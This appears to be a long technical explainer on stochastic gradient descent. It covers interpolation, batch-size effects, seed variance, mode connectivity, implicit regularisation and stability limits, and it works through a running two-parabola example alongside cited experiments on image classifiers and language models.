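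Interpolation means that one setting of the parameters, w*, minimises the loss on every example at once. The name comes from curves that pass through every data point. Models with more parameters than training examples can often interpolate, much as a system with more unknowns than equations usually has a solution.

Interpolation is a condition on a single point, and it leaves open how fast the noise fades on the way there. Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt (2019), in *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models*, use a stricter requirement, the strong growth condition. It holds if there is a number ρ such that, for all parameters w,

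average over i of |∇fᵢ(w)|² ≤ ρ|G(w)|².

Strong growth implies interpolation, because it requires every example's gradient to be zero wherever G is zero. The left-hand side of the condition equals |G|² + tr(Σ), so strong growth is equivalent to the gradient noise scale never exceeding ρ − 1. In the example with the shared minimum, ρ is 1.64. In the original example, no ρ is large enough, because at x = 0.6 the average slope is zero but the batch slopes are not.

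Under strong growth, the noise term in the one-step inequality shrinks along with |G|². A step on one example with a constant learning rate of 1/(ρλ) then lowers the expected loss by at least |G|²/(2ρλ). For non-convex losses, this makes the bound on the smallest expected squared gradient fall like 1/K instead of 1/√K. Full gradients give the same rate, apart from the factor ρ. However, a small gradient doesn't guarantee a low loss.

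### Ma, Bassily and Belkin's exponential rate

Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, worked out what interpolation implies for the choice of batch size. They assume convex losses whose minimum is zero. The curvature of a single example's loss goes up to β, and that of the training objective lies between μ and λ. For batches of b examples and a constant learning rate

η = b/(β + λ(b − 1)),

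the expected training loss after t steps is at most

½λ(1 − ημ)ᵗ · |w₀ − w*|²,

where w₀ is the starting point. This bound shrinks exponentially, as it does for full gradient descent. Ma and colleagues trace results of this kind back to Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving systems of linear equations, which satisfies one equation at a time.

Batch size affects the bound only through η. For small b, η grows almost in proportion to b, so one step on a batch of ten does about as much as ten steps on single examples. For large b, η levels off near 1/λ, and a step does almost as much as a full-gradient step. Ma and colleagues place the boundary at a critical batch size of β/λ + 1. If β were 1,000 and λ were 10, the critical batch size would be 101. Compared with training on single examples, a batch of 10 would cut the number of steps by a factor of about 9, a batch of 101 by about 50, and a batch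 of 1,000 by about 91. No batch could cut it by more than a factor of 100.

This curve has the same form as the one McCandlish and colleagues derived from the noise scale, with β/λ − 1 in place of S_H. But Ma and colleagues' critical batch size depends only on curvatures that hold for the whole run, so it stays fixed, whereas the critical batch size measured for the OLMo models rose during training. Ma and colleagues' estimates fit their own data sets much better. There, the critical batch size was typically several orders of magnitude smaller than the data set, so small-batch SGD needed at least a thousand times less computation than full gradient descent.

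Interpolation also makes it less risky to choose the step size by searching along a single batch's loss, a method that worked poorly in Mutschler and Zell's experiments. *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime* (2026) proves that, for smooth convex losses with a shared minimum, a more cautious version of this search gives step sizes that meet the requirements of the paper's theory.

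### Strong growth in a network that fits its data

Even networks that fit their training data may not satisfy strong growth with a useful ρ. In *Aiming towards the minimizers*, Liu, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2023) trained a network with four hidden layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 1,000 epochs. Every 100 epochs they divided the average squared length of the sampled gradients by the squared length of the full gradient. This ratio grew almost linearly throughout training, so a ρ that was large enough early on would later have been too small. One reason may be that the loss, like the politics classifier's, approaches zero only as the model's scores grow without limit.

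Yet SGD did well on this kind of problem. On MNIST, Liu and colleagues found that it reduced the loss almost as fast per step as full gradient descent with the same learning rate. They explain this with a different requirement, the aiming condition:

G(w) · (w − w̄) ≥ θL(w),

where w̄ is the minimiser nearest to w, and θ is a positive constant. The downhill direction must point towards the nearest minimiser to some degree, and more strongly the higher the loss. Together with interpolation and a loss that rises at least quadratically with distance from the minimisers, this gives an exponential rate. They prove that sufficiently wide networks meet the condition for the squared loss. Networks in practice may be much narrower than the proof demands.

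### Do language models interpolate?

Suppose the same opening words are followed by "tea" in half of the texts and by "coffee" in the other half. The best prediction gives each word a probability of one half, which leaves a loss of log 2 (0.69) on every text. Each "tea" text still produces a gradient towards "tea", and each "coffee" text an equally strong one towards "coffee", much like the two parabolas at x = 0.6. The loss could reach zero only if the model memorised how each document continues, but language models usually see most of their text once and have far fewer parameters than training tokens. The OLMo 1B runs that Merrill and colleagues trained from scratch ended with losses of about 2.55.

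Gradient noise did not fade during training in two studies of language models, although it should have if interpolation were the reason SGD works on them. *On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (2026) found that the variance of the batch gradient in a model with 124 million parameters settled within about 1,000 updates and then fluctuated around a constant value. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) found that in three OLMo2 models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, the variance grew as the parameters moved away from their initial values. The two results may differ because the models and training data differ. The OpenGNS measurements also conflict with the strong growth condition, since the noise scale kept rising as the loss fell.

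Some theory about language models still assumes interpolation. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025) analyses why training should begin with a low learning rate. It calls interpolation "typically satisfied" for over-parameterised networks and runs its experiments on language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. The assumption probably does little harm there, because the paper studies the start of training, when the loss is still far above any noise floor.

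### Stopping before the noise takes over

Training far above the noise floor could also explain why SGD works on language models. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that these models never get close to convergence. For a fixed amount of computation, scaling laws favour training a larger model on less data over training a smaller one until it stops improving. Developers therefore stop training while the gradient is still large enough for noisy steps to make progress.

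The original two-parabola example behaves this way early on. With a start at x = −3 and a learning rate of 0.01, 93% of the expected excess loss after 20 steps comes from the distance that the mean of x still has to cover, and the other 7% comes from noise. After 100 steps, noise accounts for 97%. If a run stops after 20 steps, more steps would therefore help, but a shared minimum, a lower learning rate or larger batches would make little difference.

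Marek and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this explanation. They trained a model with 30 million parameters on 600 million tokens, the optimal amount under the scaling laws, and tuned the settings separately for each batch size from 1 to 4,096. All four optimisers they tested did best at the smallest batch size, where even SGD without momentum was competitive. A 124-million-parameter GPT-2 reached a similar lowest loss with batch sizes of 1 and 512. But the researchers didn't measure how far the models were from convergence, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

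The hypothesis also can't mean that noise is negligible near the end of a run, because lowering the learning rate there reduces the loss by removing noise. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) splits the loss into a part that falls as the model learns and a part that comes from accumulated noise. In one comparison, a regularised run had a higher effective learning rate, learned faster and accumulated more noise than an unregularised run. The regularised run ended with a higher loss when the learning rate decayed over only the last 10% of training, but with a lower loss when the decay covered the last 30%, because the longer decay removed enough noise for the benefit of faster learning to show in the loss.

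A model with many parameters can be far from convergence in some directions and limited by noise in others. In a quadratic approximation with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum along a direction with curvature h by 1 − ηh, and it multiplies the effect of earlier noise by the same factor. If ηh is 0.1 in a steep direction, the run reaches its noise floor there within a few dozen steps. If ηh is one millionth in a flat direction, 64% of the initial distance remains after 447,000 updates, as many as the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash run used. A high learning rate for most of training makes progress along the flat directions, and decaying it near the end removes noise from the steep ones.

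This would account for the sharp drop in loss when Vyas and colleagues switched to large batches, and for the gain that became visible only with a longer decay. But neither experiment measured noise and remaining distance separately for steep and flat directions, and the curvatures also change during real training.

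## How reliably does training reach the same result in practice?

Two training runs on the same data can agree in three ways. They can end at about the same loss, in the same region of parameter space, or with models that give the same answers to the same inputs. In the two-parabola example, all three happen together, because the average loss has a single lowest point and every long run ends up moving around near it. A neural network's loss has many low points, so one kind of agreement doesn't guarantee the others.

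In experiments, well-tuned runs usually reach nearly the same loss, even with very different batches. They tend to end in the same region of parameter space only if they share the early part of training. Models with nearly the same loss still give different outputs for many individual inputs.

### Batch sizes from 1 to 4,096

Marek and colleagues compared the widest range of batch sizes, using language models. Their 30-million-parameter model trained for about 1.2 million updates with one 512-token sequence per batch, but only 286 with 4,096 sequences per batch. The search for the best settings at each batch size took about 3,100 runs.

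Batch size one had a reputation for instability, which they traced to a setting of the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of v, a running average of that parameter's squared gradients (the "second moment"):

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

where g is the batch gradient and β₂ is a decay rate, typically between 0.95 and 0.98 for language models. The weight of an old gradient in this average halves after n updates, where β₂ⁿ = ½. For β₂ = 0.95, n is 13.5. In their GPT-2 baseline, with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, 13.5 updates cover about 7 million tokens. At batch size one they cover only about 14,000, so a handful of very noisy gradients sets the step size. Marek and colleagues instead keep the half-life fixed in tokens, which means

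new β₂ = (old β₂)^(new batch size / old batch size).

For batch size one, this gives a β₂ of 0.9999. With the half-life fixed this way, training was stable down to one sequence per batch.

This rule also explains why an earlier study found that small batches did worse. In 2024, Lechao Xiao reported that batches of 16 and 32 sequences gave worse language models than batches of 128 and 256, but he had tuned only the learning rate and left β₂ at 0.95. Marek and colleagues reran the experiment and got the same result. When they then changed β₂ according to their rule, without any other tuning, the small batches did as well as the large ones. They explain other contrary findings less fully. They note that Filatov and colleagues, who also saw small batches do worse, hadn't tuned Adam's decay rates either, but they didn't repeat that experiment. Other researchers had found that plain SGD did much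 worse than Adam on language models. Marek and colleagues suspect that the batches were too large, since the smallest in one such comparison was 64.

The experiments also covered larger models. With the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, Adam reached similar losses at batch sizes of 1 and 512, and SGD at batch size 1 did slightly worse. At 1.3 billion parameters, SGD at batch size 1 matched AdamW at batch size 512, and Adam at batch size 1 did better than the AdamW run. However, the AdamW run used the published GPT-3 settings without tuning, while SGD had the best of four learning rates. The safe conclusion is that batch size 1 did no worse than common practice.

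The agreement holds only up to some batch size, since the 30-million-parameter model's loss got worse as the batches grew. At batch size one, almost every learning rate and decay rate in the search gave a loss close to the best, but at large batch sizes the loss rose sharply away from the best values. A comparison with poorly chosen settings can therefore exaggerate the effect of batch size. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) also reported lower losses from smaller batches on a fixed set of 200 million tokens, down to 64 sequences, the smallest size practical on the available hardware. All batch sizes had the same learning rate, though, which may have put the large batches at a disadvantage.

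Rounding can also stop many small steps from adding up to one large one. This happens when the computer stores parameters in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, because ordinary rounding then biases the updates. Marek and colleagues found that rounding up or down at random, which removes the bias on average, brought the loss close to that of 32-bit training even at the smallest batch sizes.

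### Runs that differ only by seed

Kim and colleagues separated the effect of the data order from that of the initial parameters. They trained a 300-million-parameter language model on 200 million tokens for 16 epochs, shuffling the data once and using that order in every epoch. Each row of the table describes five runs.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Data order only | 0.0072 |
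| Initial parameters only | 0.0076 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

Their scaling law predicts a loss of about 3.6 for a model of this size, so the data order changes the loss by about 0.2%. If the two sources of randomness had independent effects, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105 rather than 0.0082. But with only five runs, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so the three values may not really differ.

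Seed variation of this size might have reversed the result of the OLMo 1B comparison, in which the run with four times the batch size ended with a loss 0.002 higher. That difference is less than a third of the standard deviation from data order in Kim and colleagues' model. Larger models trained on far more text could vary less, though.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 language-model runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run made 143,000 updates on the Pile, a collection of English text. Here the seed changed both the initial parameters and the batches. The training program shuffled the documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so different runs didn't even share the same sequences. Accuracy was still generally consistent across seeds. On the four question sets where all the models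 beat chance, only two of the 50 runs ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size.

Both outliers were 410-million-parameter models, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Their parameters had started to change in unusual ways long before their accuracy suffered. Van der Wal and colleagues described each saved checkpoint with statistics such as the average size and spread of the weights, then fitted a model that assigned the checkpoints to five states. Normal runs went through the states in order, while the two outliers entered one of the states too early, missed the usual next one and later returned to an earlier state. Reliably predicting final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates, so the method isn't yet a useful early warning. Two runs are too few to conclude that larger models are less reliable, but they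 are a reason for caution about extending the results beyond 410 million parameters.

### Is a lucky seed a better model?

Models trained with different seeds may be equally good even when their final accuracy differs. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, test accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

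The best seeds scored well mostly by chance. Jordan divided the 10,000 test images into two halves and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, these runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

An explanation is that each run makes its errors almost independently from one image to the next. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual share was 21.83%. Write εᵢ for the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n for the number of test images. With independent errors, the variance of test accuracy between runs is

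(1/n²) · Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The excess variance gives an estimate of how much the models really differ. After a tiny correction for the size of the test set, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.033 points in accuracy on the whole distribution the test images come from. So about 95% of the variance in test accuracy comes from having only 10,000 test images.

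Jordan also found cases where the seed does affect quality. After only 4 epochs of training, the standard deviation of true accuracy across seeds was 0.52 points. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-large (training it further on a narrower task) gave a standard deviation of 2.08 points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-base. Seeds also differed more on images unlike the training data. Long, stable runs therefore reach near-identical quality on familiar data, but SGD doesn't guarantee it.

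### Copying a network partway through training

Equal losses leave open whether the runs found the same solution. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced a test called instability analysis. They train a network for k updates, make two copies, and train both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measure the error of networks whose parameters lie on the straight line between the two results. If W₁ and W₂ are the final parameters and E is the error rate, the height of the barrier between them is

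max of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) for α from 0 to 1, minus ½(E(W₁) + E(W₂)).

With a convex loss, such as the one in the two-parabola example, the loss along the line between two points never exceeds the higher of the losses at its ends. Two good networks with a tall barrier between them therefore don't lie in the same bowl. If there is no barrier, the networks have linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues count any barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier, and call a network stable from the value of k at which its copies meet this standard.

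When the copies separated at the very start of training, only the smallest of five image classifiers was stable. For the other four, both trained copies performed well, but error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing. These four became stable when the copies separated later in training, as measured on test images.

| Network | Training data | Stable from | Share of training |
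|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | update 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | update 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than this, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any point that Frankle and colleagues tested. To check whether later copies were stable only because they had less time to drift apart, they gave the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full-length training run regardless of when they separated. The results hardly changed.

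Networks in the same region can still be far apart. Copies of ResNet-20 that separated at update 2,000 ended up more than half as far apart as the network moves during all of training. A barrier on the straight line between two networks also doesn't rule out another path without one. Earlier researchers had found curved paths of constant error between image classifiers that started from different initial parameters.

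### A change to one weight

Copies can end up in different regions even when they train on the same batches. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of networks on identical batches in the same order, with all other randomness fixed, and made one small change to the parameters of one network. Changing a single weight of a ResNet-20 at the start was enough to cause a barrier between the two networks at the end of training. Equally small changes made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. Halfway through, a change had to be about a tenth as large as the initial weights to produce any barrier.

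This sensitivity may explain why data order and initial parameters had such similar effects on the loss in Kim and colleagues' runs. If almost any early difference changes where a run ends up, a second difference adds little. Slower warm-up of the learning rate, larger batches, and a wider but shallower network all reduced the sensitivity, but combining slower warm-up with the wider network didn't remove it.

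Two networks can also have different parameters and still compute the same function, because swapping two neurons along with their connections doesn't change the output. Kwok and colleagues searched for the reordering of neurons that brought each pair of networks closest together, but this didn't lower the barriers. Their search could have missed a better reordering, but the same method lowers barriers between networks with different initial parameters, so its failure here suggests that the networks had learned different functions.

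There is less evidence for language models. When Kim and colleagues averaged the parameters of separately pre-trained models, the averaged model performed close to chance on benchmarks. When the models had all continued training from the same pre-trained model, averaging worked slightly better than combining their predictions. This fits the pattern in image classifiers, where shared early training keeps runs in the same region. But more shared training doesn't always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pre-training updates, and on two of the five tasks the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers. Longer pre-training also made an OLMo model less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems.

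### Same accuracy, different answers

Jordan's numbers also imply that two equally accurate models disagree on many images. The sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all images is the expected number of images that one run gets wrong and another gets right. A predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points on 10,000 images is 14.5 images, so the sum is 14.5², or about 210. The average run makes about 558 errors, so a second run gets more than a third of those images right and makes about 210 errors on images the first run got right.

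The disagreement between language models is larger. van der Wal and colleagues compared answers to multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after around 1,000 updates, fell to about 0.5 by update 10,000, and stayed there. If two models would agree on a quarter of questions by chance, as with four equally popular options, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62%. The early peak is probably misleading, because the models may all have been choosing the same wrong answers then. The models are also small, and some of the later disagreement may come from questions that none of them could answer reliably.

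Kim and colleagues' work on ensembles also suggests that different seeds produce different predictions. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which wouldn't help if the predictions were all the same. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, compared with about 3.6 for one model. According to their scaling law, a single model trained on the same data couldn't get below 3.43 at any size. Varying only the data order provided most of the benefit of an ensemble, and slightly more than varying only the initial parameters.

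Ending in the same region doesn't seem to remove these differences. In Frankle and colleagues' full-size networks, two copies generally classified about as many images differently when they separated after the network became stable as when they separated at the start. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with lower barriers between them had more similar internal activations, but even pairs without a barrier differed somewhat. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two experiments measured different things and Kwok and colleagues used the same batches for both networks in each pair.

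Jordan's analysis builds on an earlier finding that, among images which 30–40% of runs label as cats, roughly 30–40% are cats. When runs with different seeds disagree, the share that choose a label is therefore a fair estimate of the probability that the label is correct, at least for images that resemble the training data.

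## What changes when the steps are large?

Very small steps on different batches add up to almost the same movement as steps on the batches' average loss. At the learning rates engineers use, the difference is large enough to shift the point around which SGD settles, so training in effect minimises a slightly different objective. Even larger steps overshoot, and SGD may not settle at all.

### Shuffled batches settle in a different place

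Suppose that training in the two-parabola example now shuffles the batches, so that every pass uses A (curvature 9, minimum at 1) and B (curvature 1, minimum at −3) once each, in random order. A pass that starts at x ends at

A then B: (1 − η)(1 − 9η)x + 6η − 9η²

B then A: (1 − η)(1 − 9η)x + 6η + 27η².

In the long run, the mean of x is the same at the end of a pass as at the start. Averaging the two orders then gives

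mean of x = (6 + 9η)/(10 − 9η).

At a learning rate of 0.05, the mean is 6.45/9.55, or about 0.675. Independent draws would have kept it at 0.6, where the training loss is lowest.

The shift comes from the second step of each pass. From x = 0.6, a step on B moves x down by 3.6η. This makes A's slope steeper by 9 × 3.6η, so the next step, on A, moves x up by an extra 32.4η². In the other order, the step on A moves x up by 3.6η, B's slope grows by only 3.6η, and the step on B moves x down by an extra 3.6η². On average, each pass therefore moves x an extra 14.4η² towards A's minimum. With independent draws, A can also follow A, which makes the second step shorter by 32.4η², and B can follow B, which makes it shorter by 3.6η². All four pairs are equally likely, so these changes cancel on average.

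### A penalty on the batch gradients

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a general version of this result. If the learning rate is small but not negligible, the mean of shuffled SGD stays close to the path of gradient flow (descent in infinitely small steps) on the modified loss

L(w) + (η/4) · (average over batches of |gₖ(w)|²),

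where gₖ is the gradient of batch k. SGD therefore behaves as though the training objective included a penalty on long batch gradients, though no one put it there. Researchers call such an effect implicit regularisation.

In the example, the average squared slope is ½[81(x − 1)² + (x + 3)²], which is lowest at x = 0.95. Adding the penalty moves the minimum of the loss from 0.6 to (3 + 19.5η)/(5 + 20.5η). At a learning rate of 0.05, this formula gives 0.660, while the exact value is 0.675. At 0.01, it gives 0.6138, while the exact value is 0.6145. Expanded in powers of η, the formula and the exact solution both begin 0.6 + 1.44η and differ only in higher powers.

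The penalty follows from a short calculation. Let Hₖ be the Hessian of batch k, and let m be the number of batches in a pass. By the time batch k comes up, each earlier batch j has moved the parameters by −ηgⱼ, which changes gₖ by −ηHₖgⱼ. Any batch j comes before batch k in half of all orders. On average, a pass therefore moves the parameters by

−η · Σ gₖ + ½η² · Σ Hₖgⱼ, with the second sum over all pairs in which j ≠ k.

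Gradient flow on the plain training objective gives the same expression, except that its second sum also includes the pairs with j = k. The difference is −½η² · Σ Hₖgₖ. Since Hₖgₖ is half the gradient of |gₖ|², this difference equals the movement that the penalty causes over one pass.

The calculation treats a whole pass through the data as a short movement of the parameters, so ηm has to be small. This assumption is reasonable for a small data set that the model sees many times, but not for a language model trained in a single pass, which contains hundreds of thousands of updates and takes the parameters from random values to their final ones.

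The average squared length of a batch gradient is |G|² plus a noise term of about tr(Σ)/b. The |G|² part of the penalty is also present in full-gradient descent, and using batches adds the noise part. When the noise is 5.5 times as long as the signal, as in the earlier worked case, the noise part is about 30 times as large as the |G|² part. The noise part of the penalty is proportional to η/b, so a higher learning rate or a smaller batch strengthens it.

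Momentum adds penalties of its own. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, study SGD with momentum, where the weight of a past gradient shrinks by a factor β at every step. Averaged over the possible data orders, this memory adds

η · β/(2(1 − β)²) · |G|² + η · β/(2(1 − β²)) · tr(Σ)/b

to the loss. At the common value β = 0.9, the coefficients are 45η and about 2.4η. The corresponding terms for Adam can have the opposite sign and favour regions where the loss is sharply curved. With large batches, raising Adam's decay rate β₂ strengthens this tendency. With small batches, it can counteract it. The theory puts the changeover at a batch size that depends on the simple noise scale, and Cattaneo and Shigida's language-model experiments agree with its qualitative predictions. So "small batches favour flat regions" is not a safe rule for every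 optimiser.

### Noise pushes towards flatter regions

Independent draws don't shift the mean in the two-parabola example because each curvature is the same everywhere. A neural network's curvature varies, and noise can then have a lasting effect without any shuffling. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a valley whose floor is level but whose walls are steeper in some places than in others:

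loss = ½g(y)x²,

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from its floor, and g(y) is the curvature of the walls. Without noise, x goes to zero and nothing moves y. Noise keeps knocking x away from zero, and whenever x isn't zero, the loss is lower where the walls are less steep. Averaged over the fluctuations in x, y moves as though it were going downhill on a multiple of T·ln g(y). The "temperature" T is roughly proportional to η/b.

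They tested this on image classifiers. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and found a curved path of low loss between the networks in each pair. The curvature of the loss rose sharply along the path and fell again only near its ends. They then started SGD from points on the path and projected every update back onto it. The networks moved to the nearer end, and did so faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. Near the end, they kept moving towards it even though the loss was rising slightly. This could help explain why runs stay in separate regions of parameter space even when a path without a loss barrier connects them.

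*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee) proves a related result for training with deliberately noisy labels. In that setting, SGD converges to a stationary point of the training loss plus a penalty whose weight depends on the step size.

### Does this make a better model?

Many researchers have argued that flat solutions generalise better, meaning they do better on new data from the same source. The intuition is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only a little where it is flat. But rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature without changing any output, so curvature alone can't determine how good a model is. Cattaneo and Shigida acknowledge this problem and say the evidence for measures that avoid it is mixed.

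The best way to test whether batch noise is necessary is to train without it. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the gradient over all 50,000 images for every update. They started from settings that work well for SGD and changed them in stages.

| Training method | Updates | Validation accuracy |
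|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training, gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Clipping, gradient penalty, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty over blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

About 18 points of the 20-point accuracy gap between SGD and naive full-batch training disappeared without any penalty. Much of the apparent benefit of noise therefore came from full-batch training being unstable and making too few updates. Adding Smith and colleagues' penalty explicitly, over fixed blocks of images, closed the remaining 1.8 points. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy. Adding the same penalty to ordinary SGD made no clear difference, as expected if SGD already applies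 it implicitly. Adding simple random noise to the full gradient did not close the gap.

These runs still used randomly flipped and cropped images. To remove that randomness, Geiping and colleagues created ten altered versions of every image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, against 95.20% for SGD. On the original images alone, full-batch training reached 89.17%, while SGD reached 84.32% with its standard settings and 90.07% after tuning, so which method did better depended on whether SGD was tuned.

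The randomness of SGD is therefore unnecessary on this task, but the experiment supports the idea that a preference for short batch gradients helps. When every block of images has a short gradient, the parameters are close to a stationary point for each block, not only for the average. Training without random batches took ten times as many passes through the data, plus the extra computation for the penalty. This makes the method impractical, and Geiping and colleagues don't recommend it.

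For language models that see each text once, the benefit of noise seems to vanish. Vyas and colleagues compared runs after equal numbers of updates, which removes the computational advantage of small batches. In single-pass training, the runs with less noise were consistently better, for GPT-2-small as well as for two image classifiers. When data were repeated, the runs with less noise also started out ahead, but small batches often did better in the end. Weight decay, an explicit penalty on large weights, could still improve single-pass training, so the explanation can't be simply that regularisation is useless when data never repeat.

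Flatness might matter later, when developers fine-tune a model or store its weights with fewer digits. Cattaneo and Shigida cite recent findings that models from sharper regions lose more performance in both situations, even after single-pass training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a stronger claim, that flatness explains which of several fine-tuned models with the same validation loss does best on practical tasks. Its measure of curvature fell as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as the theory predicts. But among models with equal loss, curvature didn't reliably predict which did better on the tasks, and the direction of the relationship wasn't consistent. So batch noise can change which solution training finds without making the solution more useful.

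If a model fits every example perfectly, every batch gradient is zero and so is the penalty. If there are several such solutions, the penalty can affect which one a run approaches, but it has the same value at all of them. Their curvature can differ, though, and SGD is stable only at those where the curvature is below a limit.

### How unequal curvatures lower the limit

In the two-parabola example, a full-gradient step multiplies the distance from 0.6 by 1 − 5η, so the distance shrinks if η is below 0.4. Above 0.4, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves x further from it than before.

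With SGD, the mean of x also converges for any η below 0.4, but the spread stays bounded only if η is below 10/41, or about 0.24. Each step multiplies the mean squared distance by 1 − 10η + 41η², the average of (1 − 9η)² and (1 − η)², and then adds the effect of the noise. The factor is below 1 only if 41η² is less than 10η. At a learning rate of 0.3, the mean squared distance grows by a factor of 1.69 at every step, while the distance from the mean of x to 0.6 halves because errors on opposite sides of 0.6 cancel out.

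For any loss with one parameter, let a be the mean curvature of the batches and s² the variance of their curvatures. The same calculation gives

largest stable learning rate = 2a/(a² + s²).

With a = 5 and s² = 16, the limit is 10/41. If all batches had the same curvature, s² would be zero and the limit would be 2/a, as for full-gradient descent. The limit doesn't depend on where the batches' minima are, but their positions affect how widely x fluctuates at step sizes below it.

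Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, found the exact limit for any number of parameters, for independently drawn batches near a minimum. With one parameter, their formula becomes

largest stable learning rate = 2a/(a² + p·s²), where p = (n − b)/(b(n − 1)),

and s² is now the variance between single examples. The factor p, the same one as in the variance of batch gradients, is close to 1/b for a large data set. They also prove that SGD has the same limit as a method that takes a single-example step with probability p and a full-gradient step otherwise.

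Moderate batches are therefore often almost as stable as the full gradient. If half the examples in a large data set are like A and half are like B, batches of ten raise the limit from 0.24 to 0.38. Rare, sharply curved examples reduce stability more. If one example in a thousand has a curvature of 5,000 and the others have none, the mean curvature is still 5, but the limit for batches of ten is 0.004. Even batches of a thousand raise it only to 0.2.

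Just above the limit, most runs look stable most of the time. At a learning rate of 0.25, a step on A multiplies the distance from A's minimum by 1.25, and a step on B multiplies the distance from B's minimum by 0.75. Equal numbers of A and B steps still pull x inwards, because 1.25 × 0.75 is less than 1. But A occasionally comes up many times in a row, and x then moves far away before returning. These excursions are rare but so large that the variance of x is infinite.

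### The edge of stochastic stability

These limits assume that the curvature stays fixed. In a neural network it changes as the parameters move. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that, in full-gradient training, it tends to grow until it reaches the limit for the learning rate in use. The sharpness, which is the curvature of the training loss in its most sharply curved direction, rose to about 2/η and stayed there. The loss went up and down in the short run but continued to fall in the long run, which would be impossible for a parabola, whose curvature can't drop in response to an overshoot. Cohen and colleagues left open how this result carries over to SGD.

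With small batches, the sharpness of the training loss levels off below 2/η, and at lower values for smaller batches. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that a different quantity reaches 2/η instead. They call it batch sharpness:

batch sharpness = E[gᵀHg] / E[|g|²],

where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the same batch, and E is the average over batches. If the loss of a batch is roughly quadratic, a step on it changes that loss by −η|g|² + ½η²gᵀHg. On average, this change is zero when batch sharpness equals 2/η. Below that value, a step usually lowers the loss of its own batch, and above it the step usually overshoots so far that the loss goes up.

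Batch sharpness, the curvature of a batch's loss along its own gradient, rose and then levelled off near 2/η across a range of batch sizes, learning rates and small image classifiers. Small batches lead to flatter regions because batch sharpness is typically higher than the curvature of the training loss, so it reaches the limit first and keeps that curvature down. But in one experiment in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026), batches of 100 lowered the sharpness of the training loss only from about 208 to about 200. Batch sharpness settled at around 183, somewhat under the predicted 200.

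Batch sharpness is a slightly different criterion from stability in mean square. If batches A and B had their minimum in the same place, batch sharpness would be (9³ + 1³)/(9² + 1²), or about 8.9, which gives a learning-rate limit of 0.225. At 0.23, a step would, on average, raise the loss of its own batch, but x would still converge because the mean-square limit is 0.244.

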